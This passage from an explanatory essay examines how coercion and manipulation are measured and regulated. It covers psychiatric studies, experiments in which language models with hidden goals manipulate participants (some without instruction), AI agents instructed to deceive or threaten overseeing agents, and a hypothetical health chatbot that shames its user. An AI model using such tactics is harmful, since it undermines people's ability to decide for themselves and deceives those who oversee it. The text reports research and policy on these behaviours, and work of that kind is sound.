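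Rain and colleagues used the scale to find out whether patients who felt coerced into hospital were less likely to continue treatment afterwards. They had scores and follow-up interviews for 825 patients from Pittsburgh, Kansas City and Worcester, Massachusetts. About 59 percent scored between 0 and 2, and about 41 percent between 3 and 5. The two groups were equally likely to report taking their medication and attending their appointments over the following year. This doesn't make coercion harmless, and Rain and colleagues say that their result doesn't affect the patients' moral rights.

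The scores clustered near the two ends of the scale, which seems to count against the view that control increases in small steps. But the design of the questionnaire may explain this. Someone who felt moderately pressed has to mark each statement true or false, and because the five statements are so similar, she will probably give them all the same answer.

More seriously, the statements don't separate persuasion from control. Suppose a woman's sister gives her good reasons to go into hospital, and she goes after thinking them over. It wasn't her idea, and she may well say that her sister had more influence than she did, so she scores 2 points. A man who decides for himself to go into hospital scores 0, even if his doctor concealed a treatment that he could have had at home.

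In *Voluntariness of consent to research*, Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman find a modified version of the scale useful for research consent, but note that it doesn't identify the influences or assess whether they were legitimate. They suggest starting with an open question, such as what made the person decide to take part, and then checking the answers against their four conditions for an involuntary choice. They also warn that felt pressure can differ from actual pressure. A patient may join a study because he thinks his doctor would be angry if he refused, when she doesn't care either way. Another may feel no pressure from a real threat because he doesn't believe anyone will carry it out.

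People can also feel pressured and still believe they can refuse. Appelbaum and his colleagues review a malaria study in Uganda in which parents decided whether their children would take part. Of those questioned, 6 percent had felt pressure from the researchers, 5 percent from doctors or nurses outside the study, and 4 percent from people working at the health centre, but none thought they couldn't refuse. In a similar survey in Thailand, nobody reported pressure from the researchers, and 2 percent reported it from their doctor or clinic. In a questionnaire study of thirty prisoners, one said that someone had threatened or forced him, yet all thirty felt that they had made the final decision.

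These answers fit Faden and Beauchamp's theory well, because they suggest that an influence can put pressure on people and still leave them free. But the evidence is limited. No two of the studies used the same methods. In several other studies, from Africa and Asia, many participants believed they weren't free to refuse or withdraw. Those surveys don't show whether researchers had pressured the participants or the participants had misunderstood their position.

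People can also feel strong pressure without changing their decision. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman interviewed a woman who had joined a drug treatment study although her Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor had pressed her not to. She cried as she described the pressure and called it wrong and unfair, but she was sure that it hadn't affected her decision.

In her reply to Nelson and colleagues, Blumenthal-Barby argues that people's own perceptions are an unreliable measure of influence, because research in behavioural economics and cognitive science has found that people have little insight into what controls their decisions. This matters more as health officials borrow techniques from behavioural economics, many of which work without being noticed. A patient who agreed to an operation because her surgeon mentioned only the survival rate will probably report that nobody influenced her.

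In one study that Appelbaum and his colleagues review, researchers asked members of a jury pool to imagine being offered $500 to join a trial of a blood pressure drug. Most thought the money would influence other people's decisions but not their own. Unless they were unusual, they can't have been right about both.

Self-reports are still useful for influence that people can see. In psychiatric admissions, for example, threats, orders and legal commitment are associated with higher scores on the MacArthur scale, but persuasion is not. The scale works best at the coercive end of the continuum, where most people can recognize a problem without a questionnaire, and worst in the middle.

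### Ranking what the influencer did

An observer can avoid the problem of unnoticed influence by looking at the influencer instead. The psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum (the same Appelbaum) arranged the pressures that staff put on patients as a ladder. Valenti and Giacco (2022), in *Persuasion or coercion?*, describe four rungs, with compulsory treatment above them. One of their written cases concerns a man of forty with schizophrenia who lives alone, hears distressing voices and won't take medication. His clinician could try any of these:

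- **Persuasion:** explaining why the medication matters and what may happen without it.
- **Interpersonal leverage:** reminding him, in effect, of past favours. The clinician has often saved him from eviction, and now says it is frustrating to go on caring for him unless he engages more with treatment.
- **Inducement:** promising to support his application for money for a television if he engages more.
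- **Threat:** telling him that the team will help him avoid eviction again only if he takes the medication or regularly attends a drop-in centre.

The ladder ranks threats above inducements but doesn't show how far above. The ranking also depends on a moral judgement. The clinician offers conditional help with both the television and the eviction, and the difference is whether the man can already count on that help. If the team owes him help with his landlord, making it conditional threatens him with a loss. If the help was always a favour, the same words are an offer, which is one rung lower.

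Mental health staff disagree about where these pressures fall between persuasion and coercion. Valenti and Giacco reanalysed 36 focus groups with 227 professionals, mostly psychiatrists, nurses and psychologists, from Canada, Mexico, Chile, Croatia, the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Italy and Spain. A facilitator gave each group definitions of the four pressures and cases like the one above. Participants discussed whether each pressure amounted to coercion and disagreed about all four.

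A Norwegian nurse thought of persuasion as giving patients good information and listening to their worries, while an Italian psychiatrist said that in skilled hands it could become a kind of psychological violence. A Spanish psychologist described inducement as negotiation, but a Canadian psychiatrist called it manipulation. One participant in the United Kingdom said that inducement and threat lie on a sliding scale, from "you can have leave if you do this" to "we'll take your leave away if you don't". In one example of a threat, a clinician warns a mother who is refusing treatment that her visit with her daughters might have to be cancelled, but an Italian psychiatrist saw this as a realistic account of what could happen.

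Some of the disagreement is about what the clinician said. Warning a patient that she may lose her visits because of illness is different from telling her that the clinician will stop them. Valenti and Giacco conclude that staff saw an influence as coercive when it used something the patient cared about as leverage, reduced the choice to two opposed options, or steered the patient to what the professional had already decided. But a focus group can't show how common each view is, and staff who use these methods every day have some reason not to call them coercion.

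A ladder that sorts influence by its form also fails to account for what a persuader leaves out. A Croatian psychiatrist described a patient who had psychotic symptoms but recognized only his depression. The psychiatrist would offer him a drug that treats both and emphasize its effect on depression. He gave this as an example of withholding information, though it looks like persuasion, the lowest rung, because he is only giving information.

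The same difficulty arises in the home-care study *Blurred lines*, with what staff call sweet-talking and coaxing. Cecilie Hertzberg accompanied six workers in three Norwegian municipalities on visits to 45 patients, and she and two colleagues placed the practices on a scale from persuasion to coercion. Some were mild. One worker got a reluctant woman to shower weekly by offering to roll her hair afterwards. Another told a patient, "I will not leave until you have eaten," and the patient started eating. Staff also admitted moving people into nursing homes by telling them they were going to a café.

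Hertzberg and her colleagues put these practices on both sides of persuasion and thought that some approached coercion. By the 1986 definitions, the café story is manipulation of information, and probably controlling, since the patient has no idea what he is agreeing to. Yet on the drive there, he would report very little coercion on the MacArthur scale, because he chose to come and felt free.

### Counting tactics in conversations with AI

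Conversations with a language model make it easier to study technique and effect together, because researchers have every word, can instruct the model to manipulate or not, and can randomly assign people to the model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, did this with the company's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants (3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India). It defined manipulation more narrowly than the continuum model does, as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason.

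Each participant dealt with public policy, personal finance or health. They first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as whether they supported a policy, how to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. Then the researchers assigned them to one of three groups:

- **Explicit instructions:** they talked to a model that had a hidden goal and orders to use particular manipulative tactics.
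- **Goal only:** they talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no orders to use those tactics. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Cards:** they read one-sided information cards and talked to no model.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy study, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of their payment to a campaign group. They didn't know the group was fictitious.

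To measure technique, the researchers had another language model look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and vilifying other groups. They tested this judge against thousands of human annotations. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of responses when the model had explicit instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had only a goal. So the model sometimes manipulated people without being told to.

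The researchers counted how many people changed sides, moved further in the direction they already leaned, or acted, and reported the results as odds ratios. Suppose 40 of 100 people who talk to a model change sides, and 25 of 100 who read the cards do. The odds are 40 to 60 (2/3) for the model and 25 to 75 (1/3) for the cards, so the odds ratio is 2. This ratio doesn't measure how far people moved. On a scale of 0 to 100, someone who goes from 49 to 51 counts as changing sides just as much as someone who goes from 10 to 90.

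| Subject | What the model changed more often than the cards did | What explicit instructions added |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both kinds of belief change, willingness to sign a petition | Nothing detectable |
| Finance | Both kinds of belief change, staking a bonus on the chosen funds | More people moved further in the direction they leaned |
| Health | Changing sides, with explicit instructions only | More people changed sides |

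In health, the model with only a goal strengthened people's existing preferences even less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues think the model's built-in caution about health may have made it duller, and participants did find it more repetitive there. The cards were also unusually effective in that study, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users.

Greater use of manipulative tactics did not reliably go with greater influence. In public policy, where the researchers measured both, more than three times as many responses contained manipulative tactics when the model was given explicit instructions, but no more people were influenced. People tended to change less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the model vilified others or made them doubt their surroundings.

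These last findings are tentative because the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. The direction of cause is also unclear. A model may use fear because someone is already resisting, and frightened people would then seem harder to persuade even if the fear worked on them a little.

The effect measure has the opposite weakness from a count of tactics, because it includes honest persuasion. A participant who moves money to the safe fund because the model explained the risk well counts the same as one who does so because the model frightened her. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. Their study also had no group that talked to a model without a hidden goal, so the advantage over the cards may come partly from the conversation itself.

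The results also differed by country, mostly between India and the other two. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to act on their opinion but less likely to have strengthened it. So a doctor or developer who knows how an influence works on one population can't assume it will work the same way on another. Faden and Beauchamp make the same point about individual patients.

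### Does noticing make manipulation easier to resist?

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether people resist manipulation better when they can see it. In their study, 488 Americans each chose a question they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that was secretly steering them towards something harmful. For example, the model might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

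For 238 of the participants, the chat window had an interface called DISARM. After the model's third reply, a notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be working on them, and the hidden aim behind it.

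The 250 people without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the model promoted. Those with it moved an average of 3.3 points, 78 percent less. Individual shifts varied widely in both groups, so the averages poorly predict how far any one person moved.

People's confidence in their belief rose by about 11 points in both groups, although the model had on average steered one group further, while participants in the other had mostly kept their original views. This is good evidence for Blumenthal-Barby's objection, since people who relied only on how certain they felt would have no reason to suspect that they had been steered.

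The interface clearly reduced the influence, but not necessarily by making it easier to resist. It might have given people the ability to notice the pressure, which Saghai's account of nudges requires. Or it might have made them distrust everything the model wrote, including any sound advice. They did rate the model as less ethical, less reliable and less capable. Smith, Eslami and colleagues could have separated these explanations by attaching the same warnings to an honest adviser, but both groups talked to the manipulative one.

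Participants' replies suggest that many of them put up little resistance. Of the messages from people who had the interface, about 40 percent simply carried on the conversation, around 28 percent argued with the content, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the model's motives. People who mostly went along shifted more, though the link was modest, and those who found the model convincing may have seen no reason to argue.

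The tags were accurate because the interface took them from the model's own plan, in which it had chosen a tactic before writing each reply. A warning system for a real chatbot would have to infer the tactics from the text. To see whether this was possible, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies. They measured their agreement with kappa, which allows for the matches that chance alone would produce:

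kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree half the time by guessing, and they actually agree on 72 replies out of 100, kappa is (0.72 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.44. The two researchers' kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49, which is moderate. A language model doing the same job scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against them, barely better than guessing.

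This resembles the problem in the focus groups, but here the raters were colleagues looking at the same words with an agreed list of 17 tactics. The same problem is a reason for some caution about the 30.3 percent in the Google DeepMind study, which came from a language model judging text. That model had a shorter list and examples to learn from, and was tested separately against human annotators, so it may well have done better.

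### Scoring persuasion, deception and coercion separately

Other researchers measure particular kinds of influence without trying to put them all on one scale. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents, programs that pursue a task with some independence, try to influence one another. In most of their tests, one agent asked another to approve something that the second agent's rules gave it grounds to reject. The researchers instructed the first agent to persuade, to deceive or to coerce, and compared how often it succeeded with and without such instructions.

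They define persuasion, deception and coercion by how each works, and they score each separately. Persuasion supplies arguments or framings that the other agent takes into its reasoning, deception supplies false information, and coercion threatens and imposes penalties. Their definition of persuasion includes social pressure, so it covers much of what Faden and Beauchamp would call manipulation.

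Ranked by how much they raised the approval rate, deception came first, then persuasion, and then coercion, even though the continuum model places coercion at the far end. One reason is that it was harder to get the agents to make threats, and the gap narrows when the researchers count only the runs in which they did. An AI overseer may also have less to fear than a patient does. The order is therefore specific to these agents and tasks, and a threat still counts as a threat when it fails to change the overseer's decision.

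### What a measure of control would need

Four patients from earlier examples show how these kinds of evidence fail to measure control. Suppose each is deciding whether to take a drug he didn't want at first.

| Patient | Felt pressure | Technique an observer could record | Change of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced by his doctor's reasons | None | Argument | Yes |
| Not told that a change of diet would work as well | None | Argument, unless the observer knows about the diet | Yes |
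| Intimidated by his doctor's displeasure | Some | Displeasure | Yes |
| Threatened, but too stubborn to give in | Strong | Threat | No |

The convinced patient and the one who never heard about the diet look the same in all three columns unless the observer knows some medicine. The stubborn patient has the highest scores for pressure and technique, yet nobody controlled him. Adding the columns together wouldn't help, because what matters is whether the technique is the reason the patient agreed and whether he could have refused if he had wanted to.

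Researchers can test the effect of a certain kind of pressure on a group by randomly assigning some people to face it and others not to. If more people agree under pressure, the pressure caused the difference. But the researchers can't tell which people would have agreed anyway, so they don't know whether pressure caused a particular person to sign a consent form. They also can't tell from the difference alone whether the additional people who agreed gave in or changed their minds for good reasons.

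A researcher could measure control directly by telling the patient everything relevant that his doctor knew, promising that she would never learn his answer, and asking him to decide again. The convinced patient would presumably still take the drug. The man who hears about the diet might not, which would mean he had agreed only because his doctor didn't mention it. The intimidated patient might refuse once his doctor's mood no longer depended on his answer. Giving some patients only the information and others only the promise of privacy would show which of the two changed their decisions.

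The method would miss some people who gave in to pressure, because people like to stick to what they have already decided and would repeat their answer. Asking again is also no use after an operation, and a patient may not believe the promise of secrecy.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues came fairly close to this. After the conversation, they told everyone the model's hidden aim and asked again about its advice, including whether people still planned to act on it. Ratings of the advice fell in both groups, and on most questions they fell more sharply among those who hadn't had the interface. But the researchers took the final rating of the belief before they revealed the aim, so nobody knows how much of the 15-point shift would have remained once people knew the aim.

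## Which limits on AI influence do laws and developers set?

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems developed and used only for research, so researchers may build and study a chatbot that secretly steers people towards harmful choices. A company that offered the same chatbot to the public could face the Act's highest fines.

AI developers also set their own limits, and most of these concern something other than harm. A model may be able to manipulate people but never do it, or it may try and fail, or succeed and leave people better off. So whether a model stays within a limit can depend on whether that limit covers what it can do, what it does or the harm that results.

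### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban has four conditions, and a system falls under it only if it meets all of them:

1. Somebody puts the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
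2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or have that objective. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes somebody significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

"Materially", "appreciably" and "significantly" all describe degrees. The Commission explains that "appreciable" impairment is a substantial loss of the ability to decide, more than a minor or negligible one. It adds that material distortion involves a degree of coercion, manipulation or deception beyond "lawful persuasion". This approach resembles Faden and Beauchamp's scale and has the same gap, because "substantial" doesn't give authorities a precise threshold.

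The Commission thinks authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because violations carry fines of up to €35 million, or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The error-cost formula supports this, since a heavier penalty makes a mistaken verdict against a company worse. The ban also roughly matches Sunstein's advice to start with the most egregious practices.

Authorities normally consider how a system would affect the average person in the group it targets. But when a system tailors its manipulation to each user, the Commission lets them consider particular people instead. Faden and Beauchamp made the same choice for patients, and the case for it is probably stronger here, because a chatbot that adjusts to every user writes each message for a particular person.

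The Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's freedom to decide. It can appeal to emotions as well as reason, so it covers more than persuasion in the 1986 sense. In one of the Commission's examples, a language course that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it is open about them and the learner freely agrees. The Commission also says that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both. This difference can't serve as a test, because the doctor who kept quiet about the change of diet may have wanted nothing for herself.

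Some manipulation falls between lawful persuasion and what the ban covers. The Commission imagines a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The users suffer some stress and discomfort, but the health benefits outweigh it, so the ban doesn't apply. If they don't know about the techniques, the chatbot may control them about as thoroughly as any influence in the continuum model. Elsewhere, the Commission makes explicit consent a condition for using subliminal techniques to treat a mental disease, and it isn't obvious why smokers should get less protection.

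Other EU laws apply to some of this middle ground. The law against misleading and aggressive sales practices doesn't require significant harm, and the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using interface designs that mislead or coerce people. The EU's Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. If a clinic's chatbot quoted only the survival rate of an operation the clinic was selling, the clinic couldn't defend itself just by pointing out that the figure was true.

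### A chatbot that shames its user

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that looks at its user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." He uses the case to ask how a designer could tell whether a message is manipulative. The case is also a good test of Article 5(1)(a). If a company offers the assistant to the public in France, the first condition is satisfied.

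It is less clear that shaming is a banned technique. The remark isn't subliminal and gives no false information, but it could still be "purposefully manipulative", which the Commission interprets as designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological vulnerabilities. The Commission says that no human needs to have intended this, so the term could cover an assistant that learned to shame people from examples in its training data, or because shaming earned good ratings during training. If the shaming is incidental and the company has taken proper precautions, the system doesn't count as using a manipulative technique. The ban therefore probably covers a habit of shaming but not one such remark in ten thousand conversations.

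A single remark also does little to the user's ability to decide, because she knows what she ordered and can ignore the message. But the Act's preamble extends manipulation to influence that people notice and still can't control or resist, so the company can't defend itself by saying that the shaming was open. A user who gets such a message after every order for two months may stop thinking about what she needs to eat and choose whatever will prevent the next message.

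Whether the harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. An illness from eating too little would count, but skipping dessert would not. The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the harm. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if the company could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and it took no proper precautions.

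| | One remark | Daily remarks, and the user eats better | Daily remarks, and the user eats too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Impaired decision | No | Possibly | Probably |
| Significant harm | No | No | Yes |
| Banned, judged by this user alone | No | No | Probably |

The two users who get daily remarks may have lost the same amount of control, so the difference in harm can decide the legal verdict. Akbulut and colleagues note that EU law defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They distinguish this "outcome harm" from "process harm", which they say manipulation always causes because it undermines a person's reasoning, even if it fails or benefits the person. By their account, the user who now eats better was still harmed.

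In practice the company sells the same assistant to everybody, and harm only has to be reasonably likely. If the company knows that some users are prone to eating disorders, daily shaming could make the whole product illegal, which would also protect the healthy user.

### Who enforces it

National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The Commission's guidelines don't bind these authorities, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same kind of assistant. However, the Commission can settle disputes that cross borders.

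The Commission has separate powers over AI models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that from 2 August 2026 it could evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the Commission lists "harmful manipulation", loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that the new rules cover. It was adding 38 people to the Brussels office that monitors AI companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the first test of enforcement came over incidents at AI labs.

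Transparency rules took effect in the same month, while penalties for high-risk systems remained on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). Companies now have to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, which makes it harder for a chatbot to pose as a relative and ask for money. The disclosure rule doesn't help the user of the health assistant, who already knows that an app is shaming her.

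### What developers limit

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for severe risks from its most advanced models. The framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted Google's description of the manipulation risk, which concerns models with powerful manipulative capabilities that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". This limit concerns what a model can do, whether or not it does it. The description gives no figure for "substantially", and Google DeepMind (2026) called the level exploratory.

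Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company tests a new model before its first release and sets alert thresholds meant to go off before the model reaches such a level. Google can still release a model that reaches the level if it decides that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. In that decision, it can consider whether other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, because releasing one more would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every company reasons this way, all of them could release highly manipulative models, each citing the others' models as justification. Google admits that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

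The manipulation level covers people who misuse a model to cause harm, not an assistant that learns by itself to shame its users. The 2026 version introduced a lower tier of "tracked" levels for less severe but still significant risks, though none of them is for manipulation.

OpenAI used to grade persuasion more explicitly. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion. Medium meant that a model's writing was about as persuasive as an ordinary article on a popular website, and high meant that it was about as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a country, such as a successful party organizer. A critical model could get almost anyone to act against their natural interests. OpenAI would release only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place.

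This scale of influence differed from Faden and Beauchamp's. It measured how well a model changes minds, so a model that convinced a whole country with excellent arguments would have rated high. That may be sensible for a company worried about concentrated power over opinion, but it doesn't measure manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

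Akbulut and colleagues note that several developers now mention manipulation in published descriptions of their models or of how their models should behave. In the 2025 text of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructed its models never to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, and it counted psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering. This instruction alone might not cover the health assistant, because its agenda may be the user's own wish to eat better.

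Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models instead limits the means of influence. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may also appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also warns that Claude is probably manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it is trying to influence them, or would expect them to be upset on finding out. This test is close to Blumenthal-Barby's questions about what people know and how they would feel. It may miss open shaming, which hides nothing, but the rule against exploiting weaknesses probably covers that.

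| Rule | What it grades | Where the line is | What leaves the line open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Loss of the ability to decide, and harm | Both must be large enough | "Appreciably", "significant" |
| Google's manipulation level | What a model could do if people misused it | Systematic and substantial change where the stakes are high | "Substantially", "high stakes" |
| OpenAI's persuasion category (2023–2025) | How persuasive a model's writing is | Release at medium or lower | Which human writers to compare it with |
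| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | No quantity, since it sorts means of influence | Between legitimate means and exploiting weaknesses | Which appeals to emotion are relevant |

A company's rule for its own model can be stricter than the law without either being wrong, because applying the company's rule by mistake does less harm. If Claude avoids a sentence that would have been harmless, the user loses very little, but a court that wrongly finds a company guilty of manipulation may cost it billions.

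### Is the medical model too broad for designers?

Klenk wants designers to be able to turn "don't manipulate" into specific requirements, and he doubts that the continuum model can help. Like other critics, he uses the example of wearing a suit to an interview to argue that the model may count too much as manipulation. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a joke or a greeting by name. Neither is an argument or a threat, so under the model, a designer who had to remove all manipulation would have to remove both.

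Since Faden and Beauchamp object only to manipulation that controls people, a designer could likewise allow any influence that users can easily resist. But users differ in what they can easily resist. A product with millions of users will have some like the woman with the bad back, whom its designer will never meet.

Klenk considers several replacements. Hidden influence is easy to test for, but this criterion misses subscriptions that are simple to start and exhausting to cancel, because their victims often know what is happening. It also leaves people to protect themselves by getting better at spotting tricks. The criterion of bypassing reasoning is too broad, because we often take another person's word without deliberating. Zachary Kenton and colleagues combined several criteria, so that trickery, pressure and bypassing reason all count. Klenk replies that such a list wrongly flags whatever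 any one of its criteria wrongly flags, and that the kinds of influence it covers need different remedies. For example, a disclaimer may work against hidden influence but not against pressure.

Klenk prefers an "indifference criterion", under which an influence is manipulative if it aims to have an effect and the influencer didn't choose the means in order to show people reasons. Suppose the health company tests a hundred messages, and its software keeps the one that most reduces orders of fried food, which happens to be the one about shame. Nobody at the company wanted to shame anyone, but the software chose the message because it worked, so the message is manipulative by this criterion. Telling the user how much salt was in the meal would not be manipulative if the assistant did it because the salt was a reason for her to choose something else.

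The criterion handles automated systems well, but it may also be too broad. The man in the interview suit probably didn't choose it to give the panel reasons, and much decoration in software doesn't give users reasons either. A company that picks a button's colour because it gets more clicks seems to be indifferent in Klenk's sense. If that counts as manipulation, designers again need to know how much of it is acceptable, which is the question the scale was supposed to answer.

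### How the AI taxonomies changed the categories

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) rearranges what it calls a standard taxonomy, for which it cites the 1986 book. It divides influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. It then divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

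So they mostly keep the categories but don't place them on a single scale from persuasion to coercion. They still separate persuasion, which people can at least theoretically resist, from coercion, which relies on "irresistible incentives" such as an imminent threat. But they put manipulation under persuasion, alongside rational persuasion, rather than halfway to coercion. They count an output as manipulative if it is likely to change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" their decision-making. Both "likely" and "degrade" are matters of degree, so the definition still raises the question of how much is too much.

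*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, similarly discusses rational persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation as different techniques that an assistant might use, and what makes each one appropriate or inappropriate.

Sorting by kind suits people who have to fix a model, because different kinds need different fixes. A developer can train a model that invents statistics to be accurate, but one that plays on guilt needs different training. Sorting by kind also avoids having to decide whether a lie controls people more than a threat does. The drawback is that one message often belongs to several kinds. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits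 of exercise and also shames a client about her body. The health assistant would also be doing both if it gave the amount of salt and then added the line about shame.

They suggest using language models to detect manipulative text, among other remedies. Klenk doubts this can work, because a sentence such as "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or of an ordinary conversation. He thinks a reliable classifier would need to consider many things besides the words, such as the speaker's motives. Smith, Eslami and colleagues found weak agreement between human and machine labels, which supports him to some extent. But a company can examine more than the words, since it may know why its model produced them. Records of how the health company chose its message would be better evidence of whether it was manipulative than the message itself.

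### Influence without intention

Under Faden and Beauchamp's 1986 definitions, only intentional influence can be manipulation. If a chatbot has no intentions, and nobody at the company meant it to shame anyone, then it hasn't manipulated the user, even if it shames her and she now eats badly.

El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining manipulative outputs by their likely effects. The Commission does much the same, since Article 5(1)(a) covers an objective or an effect, and the objective can belong to the system itself. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, whom the Commission cites, take a different approach and look for something in the machine that does the work of intention. They separate two things:

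- **Incentive:** influencing people in a certain way would have earned the system more reward in training. A video service that trains its recommender on watch time gives it an incentive to get people started on long series, because people dislike abandoning what they have already put time into.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. The word makes no claim that the system is conscious or has a mind.

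A system can have an incentive and never act on it, for instance because it hasn't had enough training. To look for intent, a researcher can change the circumstances and see whether the system adjusts to keep its influence. Suppose the user tells the assistant that its shaming remarks no longer bother her. If it keeps making the same remarks, the shaming may be just a pattern from its training data. If it switches to guilt about her children, and then to flattery when that fails, it is behaving as if it intends to influence her.

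Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible either way. This also solves part of the problem with the 1986 definitions, because the company chose what to reward. If it rewarded the assistant for reducing orders of fried food without caring how, a person did steer the user, though carelessly and from a distance. That leaves influence that nobody chose in any sense, which Faden and Beauchamp could treat like illness or poverty, as something that may make a person unfree without anybody having manipulated her. The distinction may not matter much to the user, but it matters for deciding whom to blame.

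### Many small influences

Tests of single messages can miss influence that builds up over time. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long conversations allow persuasion in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps, and that nobody reviews the vast number of conversations people have with AI. A chatbot can also adjust its approach after every reply, which a poster or advertisement can't.

Suppose an assistant moves a user's opinion by 0.02 points on a scale of 0 to 100 with each message, and she reads twenty messages a day. That is 0.4 points a day, too little for her to notice. If nothing fades, she has moved 40 points after a hundred days. But if a tenth of the accumulated shift wears off each day, the shift *S* stops growing when the daily loss equals the daily gain:

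0.1 × *S* = 0.4, so *S* = 4

Under that assumption she never moves more than 4 points, however long she uses the assistant. So the same messages are alarming or fairly trivial depending on how quickly people recover, and a test of one message, or even one conversation, can't measure the speed of recovery.

The legal ban can in principle cover this kind of accumulation because it applies to a system and its effects rather than to separate messages. The Commission notes that psychological harm may build up over time and be hard to see at first, and it counts cumulative effects when judging whether harm is significant. In one of its examples, a companion app plays on people's feelings until they depend on it emotionally, which could lead to suicidal behaviour.

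The ban applies less easily to influence spread thinly over many people. Suppose ten million voters use a chatbot that slants its answers slightly, and this makes one in five hundred switch sides. Each of those 20,000 people takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 40,000. That is enough to reverse a referendum that one side would have won by 30,000 votes. Yet the slant may not have appreciably impaired anyone's ability to decide. The scale of an effect counts towards significant harm, but the ban requires all four conditions, so a large harm can't make up for an impairment that is too small.

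The medical model has the same limitation, because it was designed for one patient's consent to one treatment. The complaint is that one company gained so much power over the result, even though every one of those voters may have been substantially free. This would be a worry even if its chatbot had used only honest arguments. Akbulut and colleagues make the related point that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Google's capability level and the Commission's list of systemic risks fit such cases better than Article 5(1)(a) does, because both concern what a model could do on a large scale.

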